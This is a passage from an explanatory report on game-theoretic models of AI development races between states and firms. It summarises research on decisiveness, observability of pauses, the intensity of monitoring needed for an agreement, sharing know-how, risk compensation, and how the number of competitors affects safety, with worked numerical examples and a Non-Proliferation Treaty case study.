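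In the no-information case, the paper's formula multiplies the level of safety that states would otherwise choose by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), as long as the result is not above 1. When enmity (e) is 0.9 and γ is 0.5, this factor is 0.55. In the paper's main example with m at 5, safety falls from 0.99 to 0.54, and the risk rises from 1% to about 46%.

When states know their own capabilities, weak ones have a new reason to be careful, since their choices matter even if they lose. This does not make the race safer overall, because the loser still tends to be the less careful side and its carelessness now adds to the risk. Moderately strong states can also become the biggest risk-takers, and they win more often than weak ones. In simulations with public information, the risk again rose steadily as the loser's share of responsibility grew.

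Which states most need help with safety depends on whether the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. If only the winner can, weak states that might win by taking risks are an obvious concern. If the loser can too, Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend paying more attention to highly capable states, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it has less reason to neglect precautions.

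The loser's share of the risk would depend on how the technology arrives. Emery and colleagues suggest that if one developer suddenly discovers the algorithm for a transformative AI system, its rivals' systems may still be fairly safe, so nearly all the risk comes from the winner. If progress is gradual, the losers may also have powerful systems by the time the race ends.

### Judging how decisive a real race is

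Nobody can observe m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. It should be low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works. For AI, they contrast two possible futures. In one, developers only need to run known methods with more computing power, and a lead would be decisive. In the other, developers still need to find the right algorithm.

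The published paper also looks at how confident the participants sound. Early in the atomic bomb project, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, which suggests low decisiveness. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk considerably.

Confidence is an imperfect sign, though, because scientists may be sure that a weapon will work and still not know which country will finish first. If two projects each expect to take three years, give or take six months, and one is only a month ahead, the race is very uncertain. Better evidence would be how often the side leading at one stage still led at the next. Another approach is to ask engineers how much dropping precautions would improve their chance of winning. If abandoning all precautions would raise a project's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50% to 73%, then m is about 1, and the model predicts that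 neither side would drop any.

Each side acts on its belief about decisiveness, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. A state that thinks luck will matter might still cut corners because it expects its rival to think otherwise. The model leaves out these possibilities because it assumes that both sides know m and that m stays fixed throughout the race.

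A changing m would also complicate the advice to be open early and secretive late. A state that has let rivals measure its progress for years can't make them forget what they learned, and they might take sudden secrecy as a sign that it is close to success.

The trade-off between safety and performance may also be harder to judge. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged assuming that each extra unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and has a known effect. If developers are unsure whether safety research will work, they may invest less in it, which would make the race more dangerous at every level of decisiveness.

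In support of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results while investing significantly in safety, contrary to what the earlier model seemed to predict. Luck could explain this, but so could low enmity between the laboratories or fear of losing customers after an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against putting too much weight on any one model, "including our own", and recommend testing each model's assumptions against real races. Adding luck changed the earlier advice on secrecy, and their new advice depends on where luck enters the equations.

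## When rivals can see each other stop

In the models so far, each side chooses only once, so it makes no difference whether it can see the other stop. In a race that unfolds over time, this can matter more than information about capabilities. A laboratory might be willing to stop if it knew that its rival would notice within a week and stop too. But if the rival took two years to notice, the laboratory could lose its position while the danger continued. Three papers from 2026 work out when rivals can restrain each other in this way.

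### A race that either firm can leave

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the frontier, which is the level of the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning.

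The following example, calculated here, fits their assumptions. Two firms share a fixed market, and each firm's profit is

(1 + own level) / (2 + own level + rival's level).

Both start at level 0 and advance by one unit per unit of time, with a constant hazard of 0.1.

A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It gains by advancing as long as the percentage rise is larger than the hazard. The table shows the rise when both firms have reached the same level and the rival stays there.

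| Level both firms have reached | Rise in profit per unit of further advance | Hazard per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 10% |

Below 4, a firm would keep going even if its rival had just stopped. Above 4, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because a firm that stopped alone would lose market share and the danger would remain. Since both firms want to stop together above this level, they only have to coordinate.

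### Why instant observability limits the race

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier never goes above 4. The argument works backwards from the case where only one firm is still racing.

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped, at 4 or below, and the other has reached 4. Going further would raise the second firm's profit by at most 10% per unit, and by less and less as it advanced, at a hazard of 10%. It stops.
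2. Now suppose both firms are still active at 4. If one stops, the other sees this immediately and is in the position just described, so it stops too. The firm that stopped first keeps half the market and faces no further risk.
3. If a firm goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays at 4. Even then, it would do worse than by stopping. So it stops.

Each firm only needs to know that the other is rational and is watching; neither needs a treaty or a promise. Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the point where even an overoptimistic firm, which always believes its rival is just about to give up, would stop.

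They also prove that the last firm to stop goes at least as far as it would if its rival had stayed at zero. This is because the rival has some technology, and in their model a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. In the example, that minimum is the level at which 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)) equals 0.1, or about 1.7, so the frontier ends somewhere between about 1.7 and 4.

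A further calculation puts the stopping point at 4, the top of that range. If a firm stops at 2, its rival carries on to about 3.2 and ends up with 58% of the market. Despite the extra danger, a patient firm does better by waiting until both reach 4 than by stopping at 2 or any other level below 4.

This is a poor result for both firms because they split the market equally whether they stop at 0 or at 4, but by the time they reach 4 they have run a 33% risk of disaster. Observability only stops them from going further. In markets where better technology also increases total profits, some of that progress would be worth having.

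The ceiling depends on the assumptions that firms cannot restart and that the danger ends once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, a threat to resume could keep the race going beyond the ceiling or enforce an earlier stop. If the danger from existing technology remained after both firms had stopped, only the additional risk from further progress would discourage them from continuing. The hazard in the example is constant, so further progress would add no risk and neither firm would have a reason to stop.

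### What slow detection does

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives late. During the delay, the firm that has stopped falls behind, and the danger remains because its rival is still racing.

In the numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year. The hazard is 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth about 1.2, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth about 0.7.

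A firm that stops first can expect a payoff between 0.7 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices. In this example, stopping first is better than racing forever if the rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to notice. With longer delays, endless racing is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first if it expects the other to race until it hears of a stop. Endless racing makes disaster certain, but there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

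The threshold is as high as fifteen years because the technology is extremely dangerous. With a hazard just above 0.5, the lowest that the example allows, it would be about 5 years. It also falls if firms are less patient or gain more from progress. These numbers come from an invented market, so they are a poor guide to how fast detection would need to be in practice. But the example does show that slow detection can still be useful when both sides have a great deal to lose.

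Each firm would rather stop second, because it can get slightly ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay, as long as a rival's progress keeps hurting profits and the hazard stays bounded.

### Trust and the temptation to wait

So far, trust has been complete. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm give some probability to its rival never stopping.

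With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones.

| Trust in the rival | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race forever |
| Above about 17% | They may stop at once, and the chance that both race forever falls quickly as trust rises |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. The thresholds are low, and the tolerable delay was long, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. If the technology were less dangerous, the firms would need more trust in each other to stop.

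Better observability can make things worse. Firms can stop in two ways, and faster news affects each differently.

Two rival firms can stop together at a date they both expect, but each is then tempted to keep going a little longer to check that the other really has stopped. If a firm is slow to learn what its rival has done, checking is risky, because the firm spends a long time exposed to a danger it is creating itself. Checking is less risky when the firm finds out quickly, but if both firms wait to check, neither stops.

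Or one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news helps here, because a rational rival responds sooner.

The table shows the combined effect when each firm's trust in the other is about 8%.

| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping together is possible, but so is racing forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 years | Two rational firms always race forever |
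| Less than 0.56 years | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

Cutting the detection delay from three years to one would therefore eliminate the only peaceful outcome, but cutting it further to three months would make restraint possible again. Even with instant detection, two rational firms could race forever with a probability of up to 30%.

This reversal happens only at intermediate levels of trust, and only if each firm can delay its own stop while it checks on its rival. An inspector who could confirm both stops at the same moment might remove the temptation to delay, although Fudenberg and Koh don't model one.

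### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, gives firms less drastic options than stopping permanently. They can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard until safety catches up, even if they pause.

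Pacing in this model means advancing at exactly the speed of safety. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race at top speed, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at only g(α − β), but without any risk. With a constant hazard above the threshold, joint pacing is better for both firms when the hazard is higher than

(1 − g)(α − β).

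Suppose safety advances at half the top speed, so g is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04 a year. Profits then grow by 4% a year if the firms race and by 2% if they pace. Racing adds two percentage points of growth, so pacing is better if the hazard is above 0.02 a year.

Even when both rivals prefer pacing, they may not achieve it. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α in growth from its own progress, and its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, the lost growth is 5% a year. This creates three regions.

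| Hazard per year | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| 2% to 5% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing, while racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle region, firms will race if they expect a race but can hold back if they expect restraint. They can sustain that restraint by threatening that both will race forever if either ever departs from the agreed pace. This threat works only if each firm can see when the other has departed from that pace.

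The region firms end up in can change. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the two boundaries would fall to 0.8% and 2%, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. If the hazard rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

Whether the leader holds back also depends on the starting position. In the pacing equilibrium, a laggard races to catch up while the leader waits or moves with the safety threshold. But if safety is far behind, the leader races anyway, because pausing would give up its lead and still leave it exposed to danger for a long time before safety caught up. An agreement could therefore fail late in a race even though it would have worked earlier.

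### Capabilities hidden until deployment

A firm can often conceal its progress by keeping its best system in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which a fixed lag passes before new capabilities earn profits, create risk or become visible to the rival.

If a firm can race secretly for a year before its rival finds out, and developing safely halves the speed of progress, the firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't remove that lead. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive the longer it takes to detect.

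The paper's formulas give the longest lag that still permits pacing. These figures use the same growth rates as above and a discount rate of 8% a year.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 7 months |
| 2.2% | 14 months |
| 2.5% | 2.9 years |
| 3% | 6.3 years |
| Above 5% | Any lag |

Below 2%, the firms prefer to race even when they can see everything, so no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Just above 2%, they only slightly prefer pacing, so a hidden lead of a few months can make cheating worthwhile. At 3%, the lag would have to last for years to do so. Revealing internal progress therefore helps most when the two sides are nearly indifferent between racing and restraint. Openness about internal systems makes pacing possible but can't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

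The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal work. Rivals could then see what a firm is doing without learning how to do it. Gan models a much more open case, in which laboratories publish every finding immediately. The laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none can get ahead of the others.

### A pause while computing power grows

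Observability may also become less useful as an agreement goes on, even if inspectors keep doing the same work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause in which a leading country and a laggard freeze their AI capabilities but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months. A laggard that secretly breaks the agreement has far more computing power to use in the second year than at the start, and the leader's frozen frontier is no further away.

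The laggard starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because much of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. After a year of the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within that time.

Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter a breach. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breach in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance of timely discovery. This equals the 2.5 from complying when the chance is about 32%, so deterrence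 doesn't require near-certain detection. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%. Gan measures intensity as the average number of discoveries inspectors would make per month during a breach.

| Month of the pause | Time to answer a breach | Monitoring needed |
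|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will give up at most 1.5 for monitoring. At the assumed rate, that provides a monitoring intensity of 0.056. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though neither country has advanced and the visible gap hasn't changed since the first day.

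Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubled every three months, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. Gan also finds that the countries can gain time by committing to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the limit to 25.5 months in the example.

A government also needs time to act on what it discovers. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 14.8. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how the form of an agreement affects this delay. If states only verify each other's behaviour, either can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects a breach. If they instead build restrictions into their chips, the agreement may be harder to break, but responding to a breach may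 also take longer. A cheater may have spent months secretly learning to get around the restrictions, and the other side would have to disable its own before it could respond.

Closely matched countries have less time to respond to cheating. At the start of the pause, a laggard that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries in Gan's example would accept. A close race was also the dangerous case in the earlier models under public information, but there the danger came from both sides being tempted to cut precautions.

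### Does greater danger help?

A more dangerous technology generally makes restraint easier in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, but in Gan's model too much danger can make restraint impossible.

The difference comes from what each side would do if its rival stopped. Beyond the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too. Gan assumes each country would prefer to advance alone while the other waits, so only a believable threat of a renewed race holds it back.

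With the high risks from the scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the laggard get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. After about six months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the threat credible. By 10.4 months, the shrinking window means the agreement is no longer worth keeping. The high risks therefore leave only about four months in which the agreement could hold.

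Which result applies to a real race depends on whether governments want to stop together or want to be the only one that continues. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a government that fears disaster from its own project. A government that thinks it could manage the danger and mainly fears losing is closer to Gan's. Being able to observe rivals helps in both cases, but in the second, governments also need a credible way to respond.

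### From firms to states

The firms Fudenberg and Koh model care only about profits. In both papers, competition between the United States and China appears in a footnote as a possible application. The argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms, but the results on delay and trust are for two.

The numbers could change a great deal if rivals were competing for national security instead of profits. In the market example above, a small lead brings only a slightly larger share. Suppose instead that shares depended on the square of each side's level plus one, which would make the same lead matter more. The ceiling would rise from 4 to 9, and the risk of disaster at the ceiling from 33% to 59%. States that expect even a small lead to decide who dominates could therefore go much further before observability stopped them.

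Gan models countries, but their payoffs and the price of monitoring are illustrative. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, a laggard that breaks the pause at the start gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If all that mattered were reaching that milestone first, this breach would not be decisive.

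All three papers also assume that news about a rival is accurate, even if it arrives late. But governments get false alarms, like the 111 that preceded the detection of the first Soviet atomic test. A false report of cheating could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and a false report of a stop could leave one side waiting alone. More sensitive monitoring may shorten the delay but produce more such errors. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out what inspectors might learn about a country's military secrets.

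## How shared know-how brings in laggards and more competitors

Shared know-how changes who can compete because it helps a laggard catch up, whereas capability information lets it see how far behind it is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a capability of 0.6 and a laggard with 0.1 ran no risk of disaster under public information, because the laggard had no hope of overtaking. If the laggard then obtains designs that raise its capability to 0.5, and enmity is 0.5, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%.

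Other models give less gloomy results. In some races a laggard becomes more careful once it has caught up, and a leader can sometimes trade its know-how for restraint.

### Shared algorithms and the leader's slack

Bostrom wrote about openness in 2017, when the large AI companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. He asks what would happen if developers promptly published all source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Rivals would then differ mainly in computing power and data. He expects this to narrow the gaps between them near the end of the race and put more developers close to the front.

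A developer with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. Suppose making an AI system safe takes six months of work that can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so. A long lead also lets a developer accept a slower or weaker system. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with no close rival can choose it without falling behind.

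Extra competitors add to the danger because only one has to go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three competitors and 64% with twenty.

Openness also makes it easier for small projects to compete, as Bostrom shows with a calculation. Suppose a project needs three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in time. The chance of finding all three is 0.1%. Ten researchers working together have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, which makes them about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If other people have already published two of the ideas, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed (65% against 10%).

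Shared know-how helps laggards most if the missing piece is an idea. If it is computing power, openness instead favours whoever can afford the most of it, usually rich states and companies.

### Which kinds of openness help

Bostrom reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness.

| What developers share | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Beneficial in the near term, but likely to tighten the race near the end |
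| Data | Similar to code, with added privacy problems; many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety methods | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because they can build trust |

He also sees some benefits in sharing science and code. Outside experts can check a system for dangers that its makers have missed. He thinks this helps safety more than performance, because developers get regular feedback on a system's capabilities but can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Wider access also makes one small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. OpenAI's founders gave this as a reason for their early commitment to openness.

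Habitual sharing could also reduce enmity, much as a windfall clause would, but only if rivals believe that it will continue. Bostrom suggests that a project could publish freely early on, when its findings would probably spread anyway, and become secretive near the end. This might avoid a close finish, but if a developer can stop sharing at the critical moment, its earlier openness is not a reliable promise to share the prize.

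Bostrom doubts that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, as some people hope. One of his reasons is that developers who all use the same published code may build systems with the same flaw.

Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative and doesn't estimate how large any of these effects would be. His main argument also depends on the leader's choices, because a long lead makes a race safer only if the leader uses some of the extra time to work on safety. The leader might prefer to extend its lead.

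### Laggards that give up, gamble or catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models what a laggard does as it gains know-how. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's level. In every period they have a fixed chance of moving up a level, and each decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better.

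At level 1, a state has only a basic version of the technology, which is dangerous because the state barely understands it. At level 2, it can use a more powerful version at high risk or match the basic version's performance at much lower risk. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without causing a disaster. An attempt at level 1 or 2 can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and minus the enmity for losing, with the same spacing as in the earlier models.

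Consider a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. Using its basic version is worthwhile if

enmity × (chance of winning + chance of disaster) > chance of disaster.

If the attempt has a 20% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.5. If the chance of winning falls to 5%, enmity must be above 0.8. A real laggard could hope to catch up by waiting, so it would be slightly less willing to gamble than this rule implies.

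The next table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster at an enmity of 0.6. The figures are this report's own calculations from the model's rules, using invented numbers. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each period, and the low-risk version available at level 2 has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it.

| Laggard's position | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster |
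|---|---|---|
| Behind, with a 5% chance of winning per attempt | Waits | 5% |
| Behind, with a 20% chance of winning per attempt | Gambles | 22% |
| Level with the leader | Uses the low-risk version | 4% |

Know-how that improves the laggard's basic version, moving it from the first row to the second, more than quadruples the risk. Know-how that lets the laggard catch up with the leader removes most of the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is behind but could still win by cutting a corner. A runner who is hopelessly far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance of winning without cheating.

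When enmity is lower, catching up can make the race more dangerous. With the numbers from the second row but an enmity of 0.15, both states wait while one is behind, and the risk is 1.7%. If the laggard catches up, both start using the low-risk version to avoid losing, and the risk rises to 4%. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a tie is safer than a gap only when enmity is high and the basic version is fairly effective.

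The leader can become more reckless too. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it may use the most powerful version of its own technology to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model makes a tie the most dangerous race when information is public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, luck matters, and a state that learns more can get the same performance more safely. They also assume that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so their model describes something close to the best case. They find similar results when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk.

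### Should anyone help the laggard?

If two hostile powers are in the dangerous middle position, a third country could in principle reduce the risk by helping the laggard draw level or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues advise against this as a general policy and think it may be more effective to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to use the technology.

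The help would also have to be the right amount. A government that shares know-how can't be sure how much the recipient will learn, and a spy who steals a blueprint may get only part of what is needed. Both sharing and theft could therefore leave the laggard in the most dangerous position.

Stafford and colleagues consider what might happen if better hacking tools left great powers unable to keep secrets from each other. Bitter rivals at the same level of knowledge might take fewer risks, but laggards that had been too weak to compete would become dangerous. A state with a temporary lead might also take more risks to use it before it disappeared.

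The model leaves out effort by assuming that each state's knowledge grows at a fixed rate and at no cost. Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) examines how hard states work as the gap between them changes. Stafford and colleagues expect that if states could choose their effort, both effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where the laggard was about to give up. Shared know-how that keeps a discouraged laggard barely in the race could then make both sides work faster and less carefully.

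### When a safer technology makes the race riskier

Stafford and colleagues show that even sharing safety methods, which seems like the easiest kind of openness to justify, can backfire. If a powerful technology becomes somewhat safer, states may start using it when they would previously have waited or chosen a weaker version. This effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the safety improvement.

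In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The first column below gives the chance of disaster each time a state uses the most powerful version it has. The last column, calculated here from the example's numbers, gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster.

| Risk per use | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead; if they draw level, they use a safer version | 4% |
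| 18% | The leader uses a safer version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |

Reducing the risk per use from 22% to 16% therefore more than quadruples the overall risk. Once the states always use their most powerful version, further reductions do lower the overall risk, because the states cannot switch to a more dangerous one. But the risk per use would have to fall below about 9% before the race was as safe as it had been at 18%.

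Bitter rivals reach this point sooner because they are willing to use even a very dangerous technology. Sharing safety methods is therefore more likely to reduce the risk between them than between moderately hostile rivals.

This challenges Bostrom's view that openness about safety methods is almost always good. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until those results can make a large difference, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. But withholding a safety method would be a serious mistake if the rival was already using the dangerous version. The advice also depends on states knowing how risky each version is, yet even the physicists who built the first atomic bomb were still worried about a catastrophe when they tested it.

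### Trading know-how for restraint

A leader may be able to share some know-how in return for the laggard staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when both sides would keep such a bargain without anyone to enforce it.

In the model, two states do research that produces ordinary advances in AI. Each advance brings benefits, but one will eventually lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to the state that reaches it first. Nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. Research is costly and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

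Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes an advance, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, they go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets the benefits of ordinary advances without paying for the research, and accidents are rarer because only the leader is experimenting.

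If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any bargain. If they are worth more, the laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is, and will stop only if the leader shares its know-how. But the leader has little reason to share with a rival that can't catch up.

In one example, losing the race harms a state four times as much as winning benefits it. The two sides can then agree only when one particular number of advances separates them.

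| Gap | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, it has a good chance of winning | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 3 or more | No, it expects to win anyway | Yes | Race |

When losing is only a quarter as bad, no bargain is possible. The laggard would accept one whatever the size of the gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to agree to share. High stakes can therefore help the two sides agree, because they make the leader more willing to share in exchange for certainty.

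This is less encouraging for great powers that are nearly level. A bargain requires the laggard to accept that its rival will get transformative AI first, and the laggard refuses when it has a good chance of winning. Know-how that has already leaked may therefore prevent a bargain by narrowing the gap too much. But if the laggard is too far behind to worry the leader, a leak might make a bargain possible.

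### Why money may not work

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but Stafford and Trager show that this can fail because the gap keeps growing. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without payment, so the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and would rather resume racing shortly before that point. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement can collapse from the start.

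Shared know-how avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. It works better than money when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far off, though in other cases only money works.

The bargain can sometimes survive even when one side can't see everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. It may still decide that the small chance of winning isn't worth the cost and danger. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to share one advance at regular intervals. This can work too, but if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating, and the agreement ends.

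In each version, only one side's behaviour is hidden. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need at least enough verification to detect large-scale cheating.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Their main historical example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty supported their access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep their promise and helps them run nuclear facilities safely.

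By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other states objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of these states capable of building a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft. Article III now required that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

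The history of nuclear weapons fits the model fairly well. The superpowers made concessions partly because several states could have built a bomb soon, and most others were so far behind that civilian technology was worth more to them than a weapons programme. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them.

The historian Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential for persuading other states to accept the treaty. Both could be right, since a promise can win support even if the government making it isn't fully committed.

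The evidence on the effects of sharing is also mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow, which found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This could partly be because states that already wanted a bomb sought the help. Fuhrmann also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test led most major suppliers to require recipients to join a non-proliferation agreement.

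Other things also held back the spread of nuclear weapons, including American and Soviet security guarantees. In the model, the leader shares know-how to avoid losing a race, whereas the superpowers already had the bomb. The treaty was a bargain between nuclear powers and weaker states, and it did not stop the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose arsenals kept growing for most of the Cold War. The treaty is reasonable evidence that shared know-how can help keep weaker states out of a race, but not that it would restrain a great power close behind the leader.

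### More competitors and less safety

Shared know-how can also bring in new competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

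Dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms leads each firm to spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Each firm would prefer a slower race, but none can slow the others just by slowing down itself.

The model also has a critical market size. When the number of firms exceeds it, the risk of disaster is so high that a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing.

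An invented example shows why. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Achieving AGI is worth 40 − 60, or −20. But if four other firms are going to race anyway, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 60 from a disaster. If it joins as an equal competitor, the risk of disaster is the same, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 40. Its expected loss falls from 60 to 52, so it joins, even though all five firms would do better if none of them raced.

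*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in a model where firms choose when to invest and deploy. It concludes that if the winner takes nearly everything, the threat of a shared catastrophe may not restrain rivals, however large the catastrophe. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. Verification slows the race during development but can make it less stable near the end, when a firm may try to break away.

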